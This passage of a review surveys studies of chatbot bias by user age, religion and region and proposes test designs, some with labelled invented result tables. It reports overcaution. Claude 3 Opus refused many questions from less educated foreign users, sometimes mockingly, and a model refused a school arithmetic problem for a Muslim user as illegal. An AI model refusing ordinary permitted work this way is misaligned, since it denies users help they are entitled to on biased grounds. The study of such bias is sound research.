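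Neplenbroek and colleagues link younger users' lower salaries to their talking more about job searches. That may be correct for their models, but it doesn't explain the conflict, because the young people in the Oxford test had the same conversations. Either the Oxford models responded differently to those chats or something else outweighed their effect. An easy way to narrow this down would be to run the newer models with and without the control for ethnicity, using the same six age bands.

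Nobody has explained why the Oxford models sent older users to the doctor less often. The synthetic chats in the table showed a small effect in the same direction, but the real ones did not. Later work gives even less support to the finding about conservative answers. Weeber and colleagues found no significant age difference on the political questions with any of their six cues, and none in the slant of texts that models wrote on political issues. They tested different models, so their results don't refute the Oxford finding, but they suggest it doesn't apply to chatbots in general.

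### Other studies that include age

Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had Claude 2.0, a model now several generations old, make hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to approve an insurance claim. The model was less favourable to people over 60. This is third-person bias, meaning bias against the people a model is asked about rather than against its users. The later results for stated ages go the other way, but they concern advice to the user, so they don't show that models have stopped disfavouring older applicants.

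Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, tested whether models present different facts to different people. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 subjects, including climate change and abortion access, and repeated this for 100 invented Americans. Each prompt described the person's age, sex, marital status, education and job, among other things. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the answers were. The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.67 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.91 (Grok 4), where 1 is the highest possible.

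When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max gave two kinds of answers. Some began with enforcement, such as what the border agency does, and others with geography, such as the length of the border. The people who got the enforcement answers averaged 39 years old, compared with 21 for those who got the geography answers. The enforcement group was 51% female, and the geography group was 64% female.

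Banyas and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the model associates age and sex with political views on the border. The length of a border isn't a political opinion, and an average age of 21 suggests that the geography group included many teenagers or children, so the model may have started with easier material for them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly did something like this, giving a small group simpler answers with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. Everyone in that group was under 21. The researchers call them minors and say that such a difference may be acceptable, or even desirable, to protect children. That is a reasonable view about a 12-year-old, but a 20-year-old might find such analogies patronising.

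Neither result isolates age, because a 15-year-old in these prompts also differs from a 40-year-old in education and occupation. To check for noise, Banyas and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times for one person. For 20 of the 25 models, answers varied more across different people than across these repeats. But the repeated question was about genetically modified food, so it can't show how often Qwen3-Max would switch between enforcement and geography if the same 39-year-old asked about the border again.

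Two medical studies that look relevant to age provide almost no evidence on it. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, created 84 patient profiles by combining four age groups (child, teen, adult and senior) with three sexes and seven ethnic groups. Llama 3 8B answered 500 medical questions for each profile, giving 42,000 answers, or 10,500 per age group. They report that intersex and Indigenous patients got advice that was harder to read, but they give no result for age. They had limited space and included only significant differences, so age may have had no effect, or they may not have analysed it. Their code is public, so someone else could compare the age groups.

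*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) varied the age of the doctor instead of the patient. Seven models played 137 doctors of different ages, sexes and levels of experience, and decided which preventive services to discuss with two fixed patients, a woman of 50 and a man of 45. The researchers report no effect of the doctor's age. Comparing the two patients would not isolate the effect of the patient's age, because they also differ in race and medical history.

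The study uses estimates of how many years of life each preventive service would add for a particular patient. A tester could change the patient's age, recalculate these estimates and check whether the model's priorities change in line with the expected benefit.

### Differences that providers intend

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically puts users into a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates they are under 18.

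The estimate comes from a model that examines the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age among the model's signals. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's support page, adds the topics the user often discusses. The system can class an account as a teenager's even if the user gave a date of birth when signing up.

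The teen version of ChatGPT restricts violent, sexual and romantic role-play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy eating. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how the teen version also steers users towards working through their schoolwork instead of just giving answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

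An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says this may require a live selfie, a government ID or both, and that some places legally require users to verify their age anyway. Adults who don't notice the change, or don't want to send a selfie to another company, will keep getting answers meant for teenagers. Most of them are probably young adults, since their habits are closest to teenagers', but OpenAI's descriptions of the system don't include error rates by age.

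Chatbots can also fail to treat younger users differently when they are meant to. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children and media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and ChatGPT didn't alert the parent. Longer conversations, some lasting an hour, didn't lead to an alert either. Some other safeguards worked, but the limits on doing homework for children often did not.

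Children therefore need a separate test, in which giving them the same answers as adults may count as a failure. For example, a good answer to a child with a worrying symptom may be to tell a parent. Some questions for adults, such as how to negotiate a starting salary, also don't apply to most 13-year-olds. The test should compare the answers with a written standard for the child's age, and check separately that simpler wording hasn't changed the facts.

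Age estimation also complicates tests on adults. If a researcher tests the ChatGPT app and it mistakes some 18- to 24-year-olds for minors, the results will combine the effects of bias and teen protections. The researcher should check in the account settings whether the protections are on. Testing through the programming interface probably avoids the problem, because age estimation works on ChatGPT accounts, but the model may still answer differently when told the user is 17.

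### An age test to run

A good starting point is to state the user's age as 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78. These are all clearly adult ages, and none is right at a legal threshold such as 65, the usual age for Medicare. Testing six ages can also show a peak in the middle or a sudden change near retirement, which a comparison of "young" and "old" would miss. The reference age should be 38, because the youngest adults are the most likely to get answers intended for teenagers.

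The six age bands in the Oxford study (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64, and 65 and over) are a sensible choice for real chats, with 35–44 as the reference group. Using the same bands makes the results easier to compare with earlier ones.

Fifty questions are enough for a first test. With six ages, two cues (the user's message and a memory note), five wordings of each cue and three runs of every prompt, they give 9,000 responses. The researcher should also run each question without an age, to see whether stating one raises or lowers the answer. Before the test, a doctor should record for each medical question whether the advice ought to change between 28 and 78. Salary questions can leave out 78, since few people of that age are starting a new full-time job.

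**Experience.** "I have three years of experience" doesn't rule out thirty earlier years in a related job. The researcher can run each salary question again with a sentence that does. Here is an invented example:

| Wording | Age 38 | Age 58 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have three years of experience." | $80,000 | $86,000 | $6,000 |
| "I moved into this field three years ago and have no other relevant experience." | $79,000 | $80,000 | $1,000 |

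About $5,000 of the original gap came from experience that the model assumed, and $1,000 remains when the user rules out that assumption. A researcher who ran only the original wording would overstate the effect of age itself. The assumption is still worth reporting, because real users will rarely write the longer sentence.

**Retirement.** A model may assume that a 68-year-old is retired and wants some extra income, and so recommend a lower salary. To prevent this, the researcher can add "I work full time" to the salary questions at every age. For medical questions, the researcher can isolate the effect of retirement by keeping the age at 68 and comparing "I am retired" with "I work full time". PRISM records employment status, so a similar comparison is possible with real chats from people aged 55 and over. Kearney and colleagues didn't control for employment when they tested age, so some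 of their results for older users could be due to retirement.

To separate the effect of a user's stated age from that of the chat's topic, the researcher can take one chat about looking for a job and one about pets, and put each before the same question, once with a note that the user is 28 and once with a note that the user is 68. If the answer changes when only the note changes, the cause is the stated age, and if it changes when only the chat changes, the cause is the chat, most likely its topic.

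With real histories, the equivalent test compares older and younger people who talked about the same topic. PRISM is barely large enough for this. Its 106 participants aged 65 and over had at most about 640 conversations. The dataset's 22 topics cover 70% of all chats, which leaves an average of around 20 conversations per topic for this age group. Combining everyone aged 55 and over would provide more conversations per topic, but it would hide any change at retirement age.

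## Testing for religion

A user's religion can affect a chatbot's answers in three ways. The advice may change, for instance if a Hindu and a Christian get different savings recommendations. The chatbot may give the same advice but add religious language the user didn't ask for. Or its accuracy may fall, along with its confidence in correct answers. Any of these can happen without the others, so a test needs to measure each separately.

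The evidence on whether advice changes with a user's religion is unclear. Kearney and colleagues found that answers often differed by religion, but reported no consistent shift for or against any faith. Nair and colleagues found large but unstable gaps in India. Results for the other two outcomes are clearer. Religious language is very common once a prompt names a religion, and accuracy falls about as much as it would if the prompt included an irrelevant sentence.

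### Religious language in financial advice

In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about investing in global stocks, buying a house or taking out life insurance. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which gave 16 pairings and, across the three topics, 48 prompts. Three researchers each ran every prompt on the free version of each chatbot in 2025, producing 432 emails.

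They then read every email for religious language. They counted scripture and words such as "halal" or "dharma" as explicit, and vaguer phrases about values or blessings as implicit.

| Chatbot | Explicit | Implicit | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Gemini | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| Grok | 72% | 10% | 18% |

The last column includes the 27 emails whose prompts mentioned no religion, none of which contained religious language. Of the emails whose prompts did mention a religion, only about 7% to 13% contained no religious language, depending on the chatbot. When only the adviser had a religion, the chatbots drew on that religion in 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, financial decision and chatbot, although nothing suggested that the client shared it.

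These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary chats. Someone who asks for an email from a Christian adviser to a Muslim client presumably has a reason for mentioning their religions, so the chatbot has good grounds for using them. The person typing the prompt is also neither the adviser nor the client, so this doesn't strictly test first-person bias. A closer test would put "The user is Muslim" in a memory note and have the user ask about stocks.

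The study also measures how the emails present the advice, not whether the advice changes. Khan and colleagues say the chatbots tended to leave out non-Islamic investments for Muslim clients, which would change the advice. But they didn't count the investments each email recommended, so they can't say how often this happened.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers found less religious language. For *Sacred or Secular?*, Khan and Umer (2025) had ChatGPT write one email about stocks for each of the 16 pairings, and judged eight of the emails religiously biased. The difference between the studies doesn't show that chatbots began using more religious language, because the earlier study had only one email per pairing and coded the emails inconsistently. One table labels the email from an adviser of unstated religion to a Christian client "warm", a label that covers religious framing,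 but another table doesn't list it among the biased emails.

Some researchers worry that chatbots mention religion too rarely. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about topics such as grief, forgiveness and marriage, without stating the user's religion. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. In a survey of 1,125 American adults, people on average thought religion would "maybe" come up in an answer, and those who were more religious expected it more. The researchers call the gap between these expectations and the models' answers "omissive bias".

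The 150 questions were chosen from a pool of 343 because the mismatch was largest on them, so the size of the gap is partly a result of the selection. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, but they may expect something different from a chatbot. One question is "How old is the universe?", and a model that answers 13.8 billion years gets no credit because it doesn't mention religion.

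Still, the survey is a good reason not to count every mention of religion as bias. A tester should report how often religious content appears for each group and judge separately whether it was welcome.

### Accuracy and confidence

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, took 2,364 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and added a sentence saying that the patient was Catholic, Muslim or atheist. In other versions, the sentence said that the patient identified as heterosexual or homosexual. They meant these details not to affect the correct answer, so a model's accuracy should have stayed the same.

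They asked nine models each question ten times, shuffling the four options, and calculated confidence from how much the answers varied:

confidence = 1 − H / log 4

H is the entropy of the ten answers. Confidence is 1 if all ten are the same, about 0.56 if the model picks one option seven times and another three times, and close to 0 if it spreads its answers evenly.

A model should be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. The Brier score measures this as the average of (confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right answer scores 0.01.

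The table gives the average change across the nine models, compared with the original questions.

| Added description of the patient | Accuracy (percentage points) | Confidence (percentage points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | −0.8 | −1.3 | 2.8% worse |
| Muslim | −1.3 | −1.5 | 3.6% worse |
| Atheist | −0.6 | −0.9 | 4.6% worse |
| Heterosexual | −1.2 | −0.9 | 5.2% worse |
| Homosexual | −2.7 | −2.2 | 12.2% worse |

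Calling the patient Muslim lowered the models' accuracy about as much as calling the patient heterosexual, a description Testoni and Calixto treat as nearly neutral. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from adding any irrelevant sentence. Without that comparison, a researcher could have reported that models are less accurate for Muslim patients. Only the word "homosexual" had a clearly larger effect than "heterosexual".

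Testoni and Calixto also report that mentioning a patient's religion and sexual orientation together often lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is true of some models, such as Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy fell by 5.6 points for homosexual Catholic patients, compared with 2.4 for "homosexual" alone and 1.1 for "Catholic" alone. But across all nine models, the average drop for these patients was 3.0 points, slightly less than the sum of the two separate drops.

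The religion in these questions is the patient's, and the user could be a doctor of any faith. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) varied the user's identity instead. It tested models on general knowledge, maths and programming questions with 31 user identities, including Jewish, Christian, atheist, Muslim and Hindu. Accuracy varied with the identity. For example, one model told that the user was Muslim refused a school arithmetic problem about renovating and reselling a house, on the grounds that this was illegal. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so this example may not apply to current ones.

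In preliminary checks, models took the user's identity as their own 77% of the time when the system prompt said only "I am" followed by an identity. Putting "You are a helpful assistant" first reduced this to zero. Before a religion test, a researcher should ask the model "What is my religion?" and "What is your religion?" to make sure it hasn't confused the user's religion with its own.

### Religion as the subject of a question

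In the tests by Vijjini and colleagues, religion was only a fact about the user, and the questions were about other things. If a model is asked whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb and blames the Muslim, it shows third-person bias instead, because religion is part of the question.

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell a model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. The 14 religious categories, which included atheists and agnostics, allowed 182 possible changes. Twenty models responded to each, giving 3,640 responses. GPT-5.4 then rated each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 responses.

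For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average rating for leaving it from the average rating for joining it. On average, the models favoured joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths over leaving them, but favoured leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Every model had some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 had the strongest.

Israelsen and colleagues decline to call this bias. Religions differ in how open they are to newcomers, how much they demand of members and how they affect family life, and a good adviser would mention these things. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. If a warning like this is accurate, omitting it to treat religions equally would make the advice worse. There is also no consensus on how encouraging a chatbot should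 be about conversion.

The best argument against this restraint is that the models' ratings differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavoured it. Facts about Buddhism alone can't explain both results, because they are the same for every model. About 21% of the variation in ratings came from models treating the same religions differently. The researchers suspect that these differences come from the training developers do after a model has learned from its initial text.

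Agreement between models doesn't prove they are fair either, because they learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same prejudice. The researchers are right not to infer bias from one religion's average score, but the disagreements over Buddhism are hard to defend as good advice.

The study can't show how models treat users of different faiths in general, because the user's religion and the subject of the question change together. A response that discourages a Catholic from becoming a Buddhist could stem from how the model treats Catholic users, or from how it portrays Catholicism or Buddhism. To isolate the effect of the user's religion, a researcher could have a Hindu, a Jewish and a non-religious user all ask what to expect at a Sikh service.

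### Why religion is hard to test

Khan and Umer point out that some clients identify with a religion culturally but give its teachings little weight in financial decisions. A researcher can use three notes to test whether a model allows for this: "The user is Muslim", "The user is Muslim and follows Islamic rules on money", and "The user grew up Muslim but doesn't practise". If all three lead to the same Islamic financial advice, the model isn't distinguishing between religious affiliation and practice.

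Researchers usually compare religious groups with non-believers, but they differ in whom they count as non-believers. Kearney and colleagues used people with no religious affiliation, and many such people wouldn't call themselves atheists. Khan and colleagues sometimes describe their comparison group as non-religious, although its prompts didn't mention religion.

A model may assume a religion when the user doesn't state one. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models, when they had to supply a person's religion, tended to choose Christian or unaffiliated and rarely chose Hindu, Jewish or Muslim. Users who say they are Christian might then get nearly the same answers as users who don't state a religion, because the model already partly assumes that the second group is Christian. A test should therefore include both a user who says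 they are not religious and a prompt that doesn't mention religion.

Tests with real chats are imprecise for religious groups with few participants. PRISM's 31 Muslim participants contributed about 180 conversations. On a yes/no question that the model answers yes about half the time, the margin of error for this group is at least 7 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.5 for the 762 non-religious participants. For the five Hindu participants, it is about 18 points. The test could miss a large difference in how a model treats Hindu users, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equal treatment for these groups.

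Religion overlaps with region and ethnicity. A user who writes "I'm Hindu" is more likely to be Indian, so a model may suggest Indian banks. Stating the same country and currency for every user removes part of this problem. A researcher can also compare users who share a background but not a religion, such as a Hindu and a Christian who both grew up in Kerala and now live in Leeds.

### A savings question for five users

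Suppose a user writes: "I have £10,000 for a deposit on a flat and will need it in five years. I can't afford to lose any of it. I live in Leeds and have no debts. Where should I put it?" A sensible answer is an insured savings account, perhaps one with a fixed term.

The researcher runs this question with a memory note saying the user is Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish or not religious, and once without a note. The answers in this table are invented.

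| User | Answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No note | An insured savings account | Answer to compare the others with |
| Not religious | The same account | No difference |
| Jewish | The same account | No difference |
| Christian | The same account, described as good stewardship of God's gifts | Same advice, but unrequested religious content |
| Hindu | Gold, as a traditional family investment | Changed advice, and a poor fit because gold can lose value |
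| Muslim, first run | The same account, with a note that Sharia-compliant accounts exist if the user avoids interest | Acceptable tailoring |
| Muslim, second run | Only Sharia-compliant accounts | Changed advice, based on an assumption about practice |

Islamic finance prohibits interest, so some Muslims will want an account that pays a share of profits instead. The first answer to the Muslim user includes this option alongside ordinary interest-paying accounts. The second leaves out the ordinary accounts, so a user who doesn't mind earning interest may never find out that they were an option.

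Not everyone would accept the first answer either. Khan and colleagues want financial advice to be free of religious framing unless the client opts in. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could mention religious resources as one possibility, or ask whether the user wants them. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) goes further, scoring models on how well they tailor answers to facts that a user revealed in unrelated earlier chats. One task is to suggest nacho toppings that fit the user's religion or culture, and a model that gave everyone the same toppings would score badly.

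For the savings question, one conditional sentence is a reasonable compromise, since it takes only a few seconds to read and doesn't rule out any options. Someone who knows the relevant tradition should check that the sentence is accurate. Jewish law, for example, has its own restrictions on interest between Jews.

If the user says they follow Islamic rules on money, the right answer now depends on their religion, and recommending an ordinary interest-paying account without comment would be a mistake. The researcher can also add "I don't want to earn interest" to all five users' messages. If the model then mentions interest-free accounts only to the Muslim user, it is responding more to the religion than to the request.

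The savings question has no single correct answer, so testing accuracy requires another question. The researcher can ask what £10,000 becomes after five years of 4% annual growth (about £12,167). Asking this ten times for each user shows how often the model is right and how much its answers vary. The comparison also needs a neutral note, such as "The user owns a bicycle".

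## Testing for region of origin and residence

A chatbot's answer should rarely depend on where a user was born, but it often should depend on where they live now. A tenant in Munich needs to know German law, whether they grew up in Munich or in Lagos. A test for origin therefore checks for answers that change when they shouldn't. A test for residence must also check for answers that follow another country's rules or get the local ones wrong.

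Region stood out in both studies that used PRISM chats, but few participants had moved abroad, so it isn't clear whether origin or residence mattered. One way to separate the two is to tell the model directly where the user is from and where they live.

### Accuracy by country of origin

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old.

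For highly educated users, the researchers adapted real biographies of PhD students from university websites. For each of three countries, they made one biography for a man and one for a woman, which differed only in the name. They couldn't find suitable real biographies of people with little education, so they generated some and edited them.

The table shows how often Claude 3 Opus answered correctly, averaged over the man and the woman. With no biography, it got 78.2% of the TruthfulQA questions and 95.6% of the SciQ questions right.

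| User's country | TruthfulQA, high education | TruthfulQA, low education | SciQ, high education | SciQ, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79.7% | 74.6% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| China | 81.6% | 73.2% | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| Iran | 74.1% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 80.0% |

Among highly educated users, only Iranians got clearly worse answers than users with no biography. On the science questions, country mattered much more among users with low education. Low education lowered scores by about 3 percentage points for American users and about 12 for both Chinese and Iranian users.

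Only Claude 3 Opus showed this compounding. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference between countries for highly educated users. Both did worse on the science questions when the user had little education, but by about the same amount for all three countries. Llama 3's score, for example, fell from 88.7% to between 74% and 77% for less educated users.

Claude 3 Opus also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. When one such foreign user asked which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, it declined and suggested talking about fishing or old cars, topics from the user's biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from less educated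 foreign users.

The biographies don't separate origin from residence. One describes Farhad Rezaei, a PhD student at the University of Tehran, which indicates that he lives in Iran and suggests that he comes from there. The biographies also vary in their English, since the researchers kept the original grammar. Farhad's calls him "an PhD student". All three models did worse on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers of English, so part of the Iranian result could come from how the biography is written.

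A further experiment supports this doubt about the highly educated Iranians. The researchers wrote new biographies for an American and an Iranian, each in two versions that differed only in education. This time Claude 3 Opus answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for the highly educated Iranian and 94.1% for the highly educated American. For the less educated pair, it answered 69.3% correctly for the Iranian and 91.7% for the American, an even larger gap than before. The finding about less educated foreign users is therefore much stronger than the one about Iranians in general.

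### Later evidence on origin

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) followed up this work with two newer but small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The user introduced himself as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive, and asked the model to complete a sentence from Wikipedia. Gemma declined 1.8 percentage points less often for the Singaporean user than for the White user, and Qwen never declined. Completions for the Singaporean user were less similar to the Wikipedia text by about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

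These differences are small, but the study isn't a replication of the earlier work, because "White" is not a country of origin, completing a sentence is a different task from answering an exam question, and the Singaporean user had a professional job. The earlier results suggest that a penalty would be most visible for a foreign user with little education, whom this study didn't include.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) covers more models but tests third-person bias. The benchmark puts names from seven nationalities into logic problems and compares accuracy with versions that use the letters X and Y. For 23 of 29 models, the largest gap for any nationality was at most 4.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 7B was the clear exception, scoring 13 to 34 points lower with names. Most of its variation between nationalities came from refusals, which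 ranged from 46% for Indian names to 87% for Japanese ones. On the problems it answered, its accuracy stayed between 51% and 57%. A test of origin should likewise report refusals separately from wrong answers, because they may need different fixes.

Signs of social status still affect some more recent models. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models explained exam problems to Indian and American students. In both countries, students with high incomes got more complex explanations. A test of origin should therefore state the same education, job and income for every user. Otherwise the model may infer these from the country, and a reader could mistake an effect of assumed poverty for an effect of being foreign.

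### What names suggest about culture

Models can also assume an origin that the user never stated. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave models 900 names from 30 countries and looked for culture-specific content in their answers. Korean, Russian and Indian names led to strong assumptions about the user's culture, but Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names did not reliably do so. When several countries shared a name, models tended to connect it with only one.

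This matters most for people whose families have moved. A woman with a Korean name who has always lived in Chicago might ask what to serve at a party and get a list of Korean dishes. That list rests on an assumption about her way of life that her name can't justify. It isn't necessarily worse advice, though, and the study didn't measure whether answers became less accurate.

The weak results for some names also limit what a test with names can show. If a Filipino name doesn't change the answers, the model may treat Filipino users the same as others, or it may not have connected the name with the Philippines. A researcher can tell these apart by asking the same questions while stating directly that the user was born in the Philippines.

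### Rules from the wrong country

A user might ask when their tax return is due without saying where they live. A careful chatbot would ask, or say which country its answer applies to.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models answer when a prompt doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave them to seven models in English and Mandarin Chinese. They ran each prompt with no system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer, which produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's institutions each response mainly assumed, if any.

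| System prompt | English responses that assumed the US | Chinese responses that assumed China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Give only one answer | 75% | 53% |

All seven models, four American and three Chinese, leaned in the same direction. In English, the models often compared several countries or gave general answers until the instruction made them choose. A yes-or-no test may put similar pressure on a model, because the model cannot ask which country the user means. Tests of residence should therefore allow open-ended answers.

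Language is a poor guide to where someone lives. A Mandarin speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Mandarin may get an explanation of another country's system. But the study's prompts were short phrases without the details people usually give, so its percentages don't show how often this happens to real users. The study also varied the language rather than a stated country, so it measured models' default assumptions, not how they treat residents of different places.

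The American default can also appear in other languages. For *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google and elsewhere asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, such as who the first president was. Some countries share an answer with the United States. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the US, for instance, so an Indonesian answer of 21 isn't evidence of an American default. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of such overlaps:

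US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share expected from overlap

Across the 11 non-English languages, the difference was 24 percentage points (50% minus 26%), ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and Suresh, who found that models almost never assumed the United States when the prompt was in Chinese. This is probably mainly because the two studies counted different things. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any response that included the American answer. The most common problem, found in 17.5% of responses, was that models added the American answer to the correct local one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. Wang and Suresh recorded only the main country, so they wouldn't have counted a passing mention of American rules. A residence test should record both the main country and passing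 mentions of others, because a user can ignore an unnecessary comparison more easily than a wrong answer.

### Weaker knowledge of local rules

A model can apply the right country's law and still get that law wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared models' knowledge of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, removed anything that tied them to a place, and set each one in all three cities. One problem is how long a landlord can keep a tenant's deposit.

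GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer each question, cite a specific legal provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and checked all 900 summaries.

| City | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The first column overstates how often a user would have received bad advice. For example, one model correctly gave California's 21-day limit in the deposit case but cited the wrong subsection, which counted as a minor error. The lawyers also didn't grade the answers themselves. The second column is a better guide, and it shows a larger gap between the cities. The models date from late 2024, and a current chatbot that looks up the law online may do much better.

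The likely cause is that the models were trained on more text about some laws than others. All 32 summaries citing the tenancy law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, contained errors, compared with 39% of those citing the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole of Australia. A tenant in Sydney could therefore get much worse help than an employee there, and an average for Australia would hide this difference.

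Newer models are still less accurate about some places than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of everyday norms in 90 societies with residents' answers. For both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation between estimates and answers within a society averaged 0.86 in the West and 0.76 in Africa. Someone in an African country who asks what is polite at a wedding may therefore get a less accurate answer than someone in Europe.

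People disagree about whether to call this bias, since it may be that the model treats every user alike but has less information about some places. The user gets a worse answer either way, but the remedy differs. A researcher can distinguish the two problems by varying the user's home separately from the place in the question. For example, a user in Sydney asks about a sister's rental deposit in London, and a user in London asks about a sister's deposit in Sydney. If answers about Sydney are worse whoever asks, the model lacks information about Sydney's law. If users in Sydney get worse answers about both cities, the model is treating the users differently.

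### Regions within a country

Nair and colleagues found that, in India, a stated regional identity changed economic advice about as much as religion or gender did. People can also reveal their region through dialect, which may have a different effect.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They translated 350 Wikipedia texts from dialect into standard German, and a native speaker checked the translations. They then showed ten models both versions of a text and described the versions as the work of two writers.

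In one task, the model matched each writer with adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate". In another, it wrote a short profile of both writers and decided, for example, which should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. Scores range from −1, when every decision went against the stereotype of dialect speakers, to 1, when every decision matched it, and 0 means no tendency either way. GPT-5 mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education and work, so it followed the stereotype in more than 95% of them.

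The models might have reacted to unfamiliar spelling rather than dialect, so the researchers also tested standard German texts with randomly changed letters and words. In all the models, the dialect texts produced a stronger bias than the altered ones on every trait except friendliness.

This is third-person bias, and the task exaggerates it. The model had to assign one writer to each job, so it couldn't treat them equally on any single question, and even a slight preference could produce a score near 1. The study can't show whether a Bavarian who asks for salary advice gets a lower figure, but it is a good reason to test this. A model that links dialect with low education could also simplify its explanations or suggest lower pay.

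Saying that a person writes in a dialect also had different effects from writing the prompt in that dialect. In the decision task, the two differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and in 88% of those the bias was stronger when the prompt only stated the dialect. Haq and Saldías found that stating an origin and using its dialect could have opposite effects. A user who said he was Singaporean got completions slightly less similar to Wikipedia than a user who said he was White, but an instruction in Singlish, the local variety of English, produced slightly more similar ones. The researchers wrote these instructions with a language model's help, so real Singlish speakers might get different results.

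A dialect is therefore not a substitute for a stated origin. Here is a set of versions for testing both in Bavaria, all asking the same question:

| Version | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Standard German | Baseline |
| Standard German, with "I come from Lower Bavaria" | With the baseline, to show the effect of stated origin |
| Bavarian dialect | With the misspelled version, to show the effect of dialect beyond unusual spelling |
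| Standard German with spelling mistakes | With the baseline, to show the effect of unusual spelling |

The Bavarian and the misspelled versions should depart from standard spelling about equally often. A native speaker should also check that the Bavarian version asks for exactly the same thing.

### Crossing origin with residence

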